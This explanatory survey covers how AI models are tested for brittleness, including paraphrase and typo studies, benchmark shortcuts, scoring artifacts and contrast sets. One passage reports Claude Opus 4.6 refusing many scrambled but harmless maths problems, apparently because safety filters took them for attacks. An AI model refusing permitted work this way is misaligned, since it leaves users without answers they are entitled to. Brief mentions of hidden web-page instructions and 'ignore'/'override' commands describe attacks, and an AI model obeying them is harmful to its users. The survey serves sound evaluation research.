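# Testing AI Systems for Brittleness, and How Reliably the Tests Catch It

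## What brittleness is and why an ordinary test score can hide it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if it performs well but fails after a small change to its input that a competent solver would handle. The term comes from materials such as glass, which carries a load without bending and then snaps. An ordinary test score can hide brittleness because a test usually asks each question in one form, while users will ask it in many.

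Much of the research concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next and that, after further training, answer questions and carry out instructions. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. An item could be "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:40. How long is the journey?" A variant is a changed version of an item, used to test whether performance holds. Replacing "train" with "coach" is a meaning-preserving change, since the answer is still two and a half hours. Adding "the next day" after "16:40" is an answer-changing change, because the journey now takes 26 and a half hours. A run is one attempt at one item or variant. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs on the same text can end differently.

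### Low ability, chance and attack

A system that cannot do a task, such as a model that gets the train question wrong in every wording, is not brittle at it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turn this into arithmetic. They mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, for every item in every wording, and split the variance of the marks (how widely they spread around their average) into two parts:

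$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The item part grows when a model reliably gets some items right and others wrong, and the prompt part grows when rewording an item changes whether the model gets it right. The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total. Suppose a model answers ten items in ten wordings each and gets half the answers right. If five items are right in every wording and five are wrong in every wording, the score is 0. If every item is right in five wordings and wrong in the other five, the score is 100%. An ordinary benchmark result would be 50% in both cases.

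Because the brittleness score is a share, it can be high even when a model makes few errors. If a model answers 100 items, each in ten wordings, and gets one wording wrong on each of ten items, it is right 99% of the time. Its brittleness score is still about 91%, because nearly all of its errors depend on wording. Readers therefore also need to know how much accuracy drops.

Chance is harder to separate from the effect of wording. If a model's answers vary from run to run on identical text, some items will flip between wordings even when the wording has no effect. Romanou and colleagues used a single run per wording, so they treat their prompt part as an upper limit on what the wording causes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two effects separately for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software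 tools. It defines consistency as whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under identical conditions, and robustness as whether the agent keeps its success rate when conditions change. For reworded instructions, robustness is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds in 70% of runs on both the originals and the paraphrases is unreliable, but it gets full marks for robustness because rewording doesn't lower its success rate.

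A deliberate attack differs from ordinary variation because an attacker chooses the change to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the system will read. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements and test only natural variation and incidental faults, such as a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database that returns its columns in a new order. The two categories overlap, since an attacker can exploit a weakness that ordinary customers also run into.

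### Reacting to too much, and to too little

The coach and the next-day train are examples of two kinds of brittleness. A system may react to a change that should not matter, or ignore one that should. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) calls these over-sensitivity and over-stability. Its example of over-stability is a system that promises to bring coffee both to the person who wants some and to the person who has just said "I don't want some coffee". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which language models showed both faults. Typos and lower-case text changed their answers, yet they sometimes did well on prompts that were irrelevant or misleading.

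A tester who looks for only one of these can reward the other, since a system that ignores every edit will look steady under typos. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six of that year's leading models on 50 programming problems, swapping decisive words such as "max" for "min". They then ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed had solved the old problem and ignored the edit. Only 54% of the programs failed the old tests, which counted as a reaction. That figure overstates how often the models responded to the edits, because a program that is merely faulty also fails, and the models left roughly 8 to 15% of the unedited problems unsolved. Replacing the name of the function to be written with a neutral one reduced the share of programs that still solved the old problem from 46% to 34%.

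Some edits fit neither kind. The same researchers replaced "characters" with "phonemes" in a problem about counting segments of text, and the models still split the text at spaces. It is debatable whether they should have done anything else, so a tester who counts such a case as a failure is judging the question as much as the model.

### Why held-out data can miss it

To guard against a misleadingly high score, developers usually train a system on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, called held-out data. This catches a system that has only memorised its training examples. But a system may instead rely on a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the test data but is not what the task is about. If the cue runs through the whole dataset, testing on held-out data will not reveal the problem.

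Article length can be enough. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a model to spot fake news in Urdu on a collection whose fake articles averaged 117 words and whose genuine ones averaged 35. On the held-out fifth of the collection it scored 0.929 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and wrong accusations. Haroon then tried the model on a second collection, where articles of both sorts ran to about 165 words. It labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake, although 6,677 of them were genuine. (Haroon gives this as an average F1 of 0.005 over the two classes. A model that calls nearly everything fake would get about a third on that average, so the figure looks like the score for genuine articles alone.)

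The best-known early case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task as stated is impossible without the premise, but the classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, while always choosing the most common label scored about 35%.

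The crowd workers' habits explain most of this. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody" and "never" often signaled that a hypothesis was definitely false. Workers tended to add a purpose or a reason when writing a hypothesis that might be true, and to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", when writing one that had to be true. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors." Training and test items were produced by the same process, so both contained the same patterns.

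That alone does not show that systems with access to both sentences used the cues. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into Easy ones, which their classifier had got right from the hypothesis alone, and Hard ones, which it had got wrong, and retested three strong systems of the time. One of them, the Decomposable Attention Model, scored 84.7% on SNLI as a whole, but 92.4% on the Easy items and 69.4% on the Hard ones. The other two showed gaps of about 21 points. Items with telltale words may also be easier for legitimate reasons, so shortcuts may not account for the whole gap, and 69.4% is still far better than guessing among three labels. But the overall score clearly overstated what these systems could do without the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of giveaway in hypotheses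 written by language models.

Removing shortcuts from the data afterwards is hard. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Shortcuts also don't always depend on particular words. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular English fake-news collection in which all the genuine articles came from one news agency. A classifier that read only each article's topic label scored a perfect F1 of 1.000. When Verma removed the topic labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, the F1 of a classifier that read the articles themselves fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 most predictive words, because house style remained throughout the text. A stronger model, DistilBERT, scored 0.9995 on held-out articles and 0.689 on articles about unfamiliar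 topics, even after Verma corrected for the different proportion of fakes.

Much newer systems give similar results when testers withhold pictures instead of sentences. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading 2025 models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio somewhat overstates how well they did without images, because it does not subtract what guessing would earn on multiple-choice questions. The other experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading models and the radiologists on held-out questions. The small model predates the benchmark by a year, so contamination (test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data)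 is unlikely to explain the result.

A model can score well with part of each test question removed without relying on a shallow cue. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models given only the answer choices sometimes found the right one by recalling facts and ruling options out. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) offers a way to distinguish this from shortcuts, by training a model on the text of some test questions, without images, and checking whether it improves on the others. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this raised the score of a model tested without images by 17.9 points, so the dataset had patterns to learn. On MMMU, which draws on a lot of outside knowledge, the training helped little, although another model, GPT-4o, could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Success without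 the image shows only that the image was unnecessary for those questions, and the model may still use it when it is there.

### Equal scores, different models

If a shortcut and the proper method both give the right answer on nearly every held-out item, you can't tell from the score which one a system has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They tell such models apart with stress tests, each of which probes one aspect of behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't measure.

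In one experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, using the same procedure. The versions differed only in their random seed, which is the number that fixes the chance choices made during training. When tested on working out whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to, all 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. A stress test then measured how closely each version's choices followed the gender that people associate with an occupation. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Someone choosing a version by its accuracy would not have known how much it relied on stereotypes. Similarly, 50 versions of an image classifier all scored about 75.9% on the standard test but differed far more on corrupted images.

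The widest spread comes from a slightly older experiment on MultiNLI, one of the two datasets with the telltale hypotheses. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and got accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They also tested each copy on items such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not. Accuracy on items of this type ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. So if one trained copy passes a brittleness test, the next may still fail it, even if the developer changed only the random seed.

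### When a brittleness test is itself wrong

A stress test or a set of variants can also give the wrong verdict. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The system is brittle | The system is not brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **The test reports brittleness** | Correct detection | False alarm |
| **The test comes out clean** | Miss | Correct clean result |

A false alarm can come from a faulty variant or from bad luck in a single run. If a tester rewords the train question and accidentally drops the arrival time, a wrong answer is not evidence that the system is brittle. A miss happens when the system is brittle but the tester never tried the change that breaks it. If we treat held-out validation as a brittleness test, it missed in Verma's case, where the result was a near-perfect 0.9995.

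The detection rate is the share of brittle systems or behaviours that a test flags. A test that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so judging a test's reliability requires measuring both how often it misses brittle systems and how often it wrongly flags sound ones.

Suppose 20 of 100 systems are brittle. A strict test flags 18 of the brittle systems but also 24 of the 80 sound ones, so fewer than half of its 42 alarms are correct. A lenient test flags 10 brittle systems and 4 sound ones, so most of its alarms are correct, but it misses half the brittle systems. A hospital choosing diagnostic software might well prefer the strict test and accept the extra checking, while a researcher who wants to publish a claim that a model is brittle should worry more about false alarms. To measure how often a test misses brittle systems or raises false alarms, researchers need to know independently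 which systems are brittle. They find out by planting a shortcut on purpose or by waiting for failures in real use.

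## Rewording a question when the answer should stay the same

To test whether wording affects a system's answers, a tester chooses a change in wording that must not alter the correct answer, applies it to every item in a benchmark, and compares the system's results on the original and reworded versions.

Software engineers call the rule behind such a test a metamorphic relation. If two inputs are related in way R, then the two outputs must be related in way S. With *f* standing for the system:

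$$R(x, x') \;\Rightarrow\; S\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

A tester might ask how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:40, then ask again with both times an hour later. The relation between the inputs, R, is that both times shift by the same amount, and the relation between the answers, S, is that they are equal. If a system answers two and a half hours for one train and three and a half for the other, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can see this without working out the journey time, so the method also suits tasks that have no answer key. S can be a relation other than equality. For example, if a tester shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, a system that chose B should now choose the new letter of the same option.

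Benchmarks have answer keys, so most studies compare right and wrong marks instead of the answers themselves. They can measure either the change in accuracy or the number of items whose marks changed. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 items right. After rewording, it fails 12 of those 80 and succeeds on 10 of the other 20. Its accuracy has fallen by only 2 points, but 22 marks have changed. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) would count all 22, because a system that succeeds only after a rewording also depends on the wording.

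Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while results on many individual questions change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, with random word choice switched off. Average accuracy usually moved by 5 points or less, yet for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases. Some of these mismatches were between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch on 21.8% of questions, although it was right on only 9.1% of the originals and on 6.8% by majority vote across the paraphrases. Even if no question was in both groups, right answers could account for only 15.9 points of the mismatches, so at least 5.9 points must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

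### Kinds of change

Some changes affect only the characters. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard ("expkains" for "explains") or swapped adjacent letters ("meltde" for "melted"). Other testers insert extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete small words such as "of". Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question without changing the question itself.

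Testers can also add context, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or a sentence unrelated to the problem. For multiple-choice questions, they can reorder or relabel the options. Romanou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which option order affected accuracy, but do not vary it in Brittlebench.

Rewording ranges from replacing a single word with a synonym to paraphrasing the whole question. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) varied vocabulary and grammar separately. One set of variants replaced words with synonyms, while the other kept the words and rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive.

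The tester must also decide how much to change. A reader will barely notice a typo in one word but may struggle if half the words have typos.

### What Brittlebench found

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Llama and Qwen families. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Romanou and colleagues also tried some of the models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

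A variant counted as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 applied this test to 2,400 variants of the four riskiest kinds: typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words. It found faults in five, so about 99.8% passed. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. The faults came from changes to words or symbols that the question's logic depended on, such as a split in "greater than".

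The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for six of the eight models. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing, deleted words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
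| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The losses in the first column are inflated relative to the others, because it reports the worst of six changes and the other columns report the worst of three. Averaging over all the changes in a group narrows the gap for GPT-5, which lost 5.5 points on the word-level changes and 5.0 on the paraphrases. The gap remains for Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 3.2 points on the word-level changes and 0.1 on the paraphrases.

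Padding had erratic effects. Five quotation marks on each side of the prompt cut Qwen3 8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%, while five spaces on each side made no difference.

The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so they treat its scores in the table as a lower bound. It isn't clear that more reasoning would have made it steadier. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its loss under three word-level changes shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. But in tests by Zhu and colleagues, typos in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort and 9.3 with reasoning off.

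The largest drop in Brittlebench is the least convincing. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the model copied the broken spacing into its programs, which then wouldn't run. But HumanEval prompts include the opening lines of the program to be completed, and splitting a name in those lines damages the code itself. The researchers checked the variants only for the multiple-choice benchmarks.

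People often use benchmarks to rank models. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. They measured how far the order moved with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, most changes averaged between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to about two or three such swaps. Padding with blank lines changed the order most, with an average correlation of 0.63. A leaderboard's broad order therefore usually stays the same, but a lead of a point or two may not hold.

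### Separating difficulty from wording

To derive Brittlebench's split of the variance, let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model gets item $i$ right, and let $p$ be the average of these shares over all $n$ items. Each mark is 0 or 1, so the variance of all the marks together is $p(1-p)$, and the variance among the wordings of one item is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging the second quantity over the items gives the wording part. The item part is the spread of the $p_i$ around $p$:

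$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i), \qquad V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-p)^2$$

The first expression equals $p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$. The second equals the average of $p_i^2$ minus $p^2$. When we add them, the averages of $p_i^2$ cancel and leave $p - p^2$, which is the total variance.

Suppose a model answers four items in five wordings each and gets 5, 5, 0 and 3 of them right. It gets 13 of 20 right overall, so $p = 0.65$ and the total variance is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. Rewording doesn't change whether it gets the first three items right, so they add nothing to the variance from wording. The fourth item, which it gets right in 0.6 of the wordings, has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Averaged over the four items, the variance from wording is $0.24 / 4 = 0.06$, which is 26% of the total. The remaining 0.1675 comes from differences between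 items.

Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Its share was over half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now know the material about equally well, so they differ mainly in how consistently they answer.

Guessing is another possible explanation for a high brittleness score, especially on GPQA, where the questions are hard. A model that picks among four options at random will get each item right in about a quarter of its wordings. All its $p_i$ will be close to 0.25, so there will be almost no item variance and its brittleness score will be close to 100%, even though the model just doesn't know the answers. The score also depends on which changes the tester includes. Harsher changes raise it, so a score of 50% in Brittlebench can't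 be compared with 50% in a test that uses different changes.

### Which changes hurt most

Studies differ on whether typos or rewordings hurt model performance more. In Brittlebench, typos and spacing changes generally did more harm than paraphrases, but Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural rewordings do more harm than typos. Kostić and colleagues compared two kinds of rewording across 23 models and found that synonyms lowered MMLU scores by an average of 7.72 points, while changes to sentence structure lowered them by 1.64.

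FLUKE has about 100 variants for each combination of change and task. On GSM8K, spelling errors changed the outcome for 0.8% of items on average, and a casual style changed it for 4.0%. The gap was much wider in a task where the system must work out whom a pronoun refers to. There, spelling errors changed 5.5% of outcomes, and switching from active to passive changed 26.2%. These averages include three small models from before 2021. GPT-5 alone had 7.1% and 9.5%, a difference of only two or three items. When the task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in a text, capitalisation had more effect than the passive. (Negation had the largest effect on several tasks, but it often changes the right answer and doesn't belong in this comparison.)

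Much of the conflict with Brittlebench probably comes from how much each study changes the text. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, while FLUKE makes minimal edits, such as removing one letter. The studies also measure the effects differently. Brittlebench's table shows average accuracy, which stays the same if a paraphrase makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, but FLUKE would record twenty changes.

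Some of the 7.72-point loss from synonyms on MMLU may come from distorted technical terms. Kostić and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write the variants, and they report no human check. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new wording. On SQuAD, where the system answers by quoting from a passage, the researchers kept the wording of the answer fixed, and the losses were similar, at 3.38 points for synonyms and 2.72 for changes in structure.

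They also report that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. Part of this is unavoidable, because a score that starts near chance has little room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing would earn on four options, and fell by 0.9 points. On SQuAD and a set of clinical questions, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

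Their rankings look much steadier than Brittlebench's, but the two results are compatible. On MMLU, the rankings of the 23 models before and after the synonym changes had a Kendall correlation of 0.98, so only two or three of the 253 pairs of models changed places. By Brittlebench's count, that would still be a changed ranking. The models also ranged from 13% to 86% on the original questions, so most were too far apart to swap.

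### Increasing the amount of change

A tester can vary the amount of change on purpose. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made variants of 100 GSM8K problems at five levels of severity. Language models wrote 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 (78.9%) passed automatic checks. For most kinds of change, a formula comparing each variant with the original determined its level, because a request for a heavy rewrite may produce a light one. Golsefid then looked for each model's collapse point, the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the originals.

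Two of the four models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never collapsed under paraphrasing, typos, reformatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, and the small open model Phi-4-mini at the second level of typos. All four collapsed when Golsefid appended contradictory instructions. However, the higher levels of that test contain commands such as "ignore" and "override", which are closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary rewording.

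O4-mini's stable performance under typos is hard to reconcile with the losses that Zhu and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, a later model. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies handled numbers. Golsefid's checks rejected any variant that changed a quantity. Zhu and colleagues found that the failures on GSM8K mainly involved numbers, and a typo in a digit can change the right answer or make the problem unsolvable.

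The size of the effect is also uncertain, because two experiments in the same paper gave different results. In the main experiment, keyboard typos in 10% of words cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 51.8%. In a smaller experiment with the same model, benchmark and typo rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 64.2%.

That smaller experiment was meant to explain why typos lower scores. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which also makes the text longer. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues compared typos with neutral padding words that added the same number of tokens. The padded version scored 66.2%, two points above the version with keyboard typos, which fits their view that broken words lower scores beyond the effect of length. But the version with swapped letters scored 68.2%, even though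 its words were broken up just as much. Conversational fillers such as "um" had almost no effect in either experiment.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) went much further and scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its 13 changes include writing the words in reverse order, arranging the letters in a zigzag, and interleaving two problems letter by letter. A script can undo each change exactly, so no information is lost. Where a change needed decoding, the researchers explained the rule to the model. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two of the open-weight models lost about half of theirs.

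A model must decode the zigzag before it can solve the problem, so a failure may reflect trouble unscrambling text rather than brittle mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. A refusal still leaves the user without an answer, but a tester would be wrong to report the 52% as a failure of reasoning.

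### What a clean result can miss

A language model that writes paraphrases may also tidy the text. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility because some models did better on GPT-4o's paraphrases than on the original questions. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.5% to 46.7% on one set. If real users write less clearly than GPT-4o, a test built from its paraphrases will make a system look steadier than it is in use.

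The evidence so far suggests that models do not find their own paraphrases especially easy. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on the synonym variants it had written for Kostić and colleagues, while Mistral Large, which had almost the same original score, lost 9.4. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear link between how well GPT-4o wrote a kind of variant and how steadily it performed on that kind. Neither result rules out tidying, which could make the variants easier for every model. Testers can avoid the problem by collecting paraphrases from people or making changes with a fixed script.

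The second kind of miss is an answer that is wrong in every wording. A system that wrongly answers "three hours" to every version of the train question still satisfies the metamorphic relation. So does a system that relies on a shortcut, if the rewording leaves the shortcut's cue unchanged. For example, a fake-news detector that judges articles by their length will give the same verdict on an article and a paraphrase of about the same length.

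Marking answers only as right or wrong also misses cases where a model changes from one wrong answer to another, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. If the model wrongly answers "three hours" to one wording and "four hours" to the next, it gets zero both times and counts as stable. A tester can catch this by also comparing the answers themselves.

### Does rigid scoring create the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers score answers. Many benchmarks use a mechanical rule. One compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores what the model would write. Another counts the words an answer shares with the key, so "Fifty years" gets only partial credit when the key is "50 years". If a new wording leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, a mechanical rule may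 mark it wrong.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers both by the usual mechanical rules and with a second language model that judged whether each answer matched the key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the rules and 0.005 under the judge. For a set of four models, the average correlation between model rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 under the rules to 0.92 under the judge. On GPQA it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A careful rule can do as well as a judge, as on MATH, where the scoring program recognises equivalent formulas and both methods gave correlations of about 0.96.

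This is strong evidence that bad scoring can make a model appear brittle. But the experiment varied only the instructions and the format, not the questions, and some sensitivity remained when people did the marking. Human graders assessed answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of consistency, since the model was either always right or always wrong on the other 73%, but the inconsistency might still matter to users.

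The newer studies contain signs of the same scoring problem. Brittlebench gives credit only for an answer letter inside a particular tag. With worked examples in the prompt, padding with quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below the quarter or so that random guessing would earn. A model usually falls that far below chance because it has stopped giving answers the scorer can read. Romanou and colleagues also ran an analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 that left out unreadable answers. In it, typos, deleted words and extra spaces cost 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning, compared with an average of 5.1 for the same three changes in the main results. (The comparison is rough, because the second analysis gives more weight to the larger benchmarks.)

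SQuAD allows a neater check, because Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways. Swapping in synonyms lowered the average score across the 23 models by about 4.2 points when an answer had to match the key exactly, 3.4 when partial overlap counted, and 1.8 when similar meaning counted. The most lenient scoring thus removed over half the loss, although any score that gives wrong answers partial credit will shrink differences. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a similar remedy. When answers were scored by probability, accepting paraphrases of the options narrowed the gaps under study by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text.

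Faghih and colleagues reply most directly to Hua and colleagues. They paraphrased the actual questions, let the models answer freely, and treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Results on individual questions still changed often while averages moved little, much as the human graders had found. Scoring therefore explains many of the large swings in average accuracy, but not all of the instability on single questions.

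Some of the remaining loss may come from faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points for every model that had scored above 90% on the originals, from GPT-4.1 to the much smaller Qwen3 4B. Human annotators agreed that a paraphrase meant exactly the same as the original in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, which leaves 2 to 8% in doubt. If a few per cent of the paraphrases were faulty, any good model would lose about that much accuracy. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of the loss.

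## Changing a question so that the right answer changes

Editing a question so that its right answer changes can expose a system that has memorised the original answer. Rewording can't, because the memorised answer stays correct. A model that has memorised "two and a half hours" for the train question will pass in every wording, but it will fail once the tester adds "the next day". The edit can also expose a shortcut, as long as it leaves the shortcut's cue in place.

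Changing a question so that its right answer changes takes more work than rewording it, because someone has to determine the new answer. The results are also harder to interpret. The changed question may be more difficult than the original, so a wrong answer may reflect low ability instead of brittleness.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the people who build a dataset should also write small edits of its test items, most of which change the correct answer. An item and its edits form a contrast set. In one of the paper's examples, a system sees two photographs and must judge whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly describes two similar dogs face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. Nearly all the wording stays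 the same, so a system that relies on telltale words will tend to repeat its old answer.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets, made by editing test items in small ways that usually change the right answer. It recommends writing the edits without consulting a model, so that the set does not target the quirks of one system. One person could write about 1,000 edited items in a week. The best systems of 2020 scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

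Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a system gets every item right. Consistency is low even for a system that isn't brittle. If a system is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get every item in a set of four right only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). A tester should compare consistency with that number, not with ordinary accuracy. A high consistency score proves little, because a few edits cover only a small part of the possible changes to an item. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets can show that a system is wrong near a test item but can't confirm that it is right there.

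### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A tester can also change the rules of a whole task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks and called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. One was two-digit addition in number bases other than 10. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 35 + 48 makes 84 instead of 83. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

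The model might have missed the instruction to use base 9. To check, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. Their chess task leaves less room for this explanation. GPT-4 had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it named the new starting squares correctly every time.

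Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be harder than base 10 because the sums have slightly more digits on average. But that should make base 8 harder still, and GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 than in base 9, at 60.2%. They suggest that base 8 is more common in training text, which fits a model that relies partly on familiar cases. However, 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88.4%, so it could evidently carry out most of the procedure after seeing examples. Song and colleagues compare failures of this general kind to weak inhibitory control in people, which is trouble suppressing a habitual response when the situation changes.

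### Altered alphabets: brittle reasoning or trouble with counting?

The longest argument over changed rules concerns letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these problems. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet, and GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly all types.

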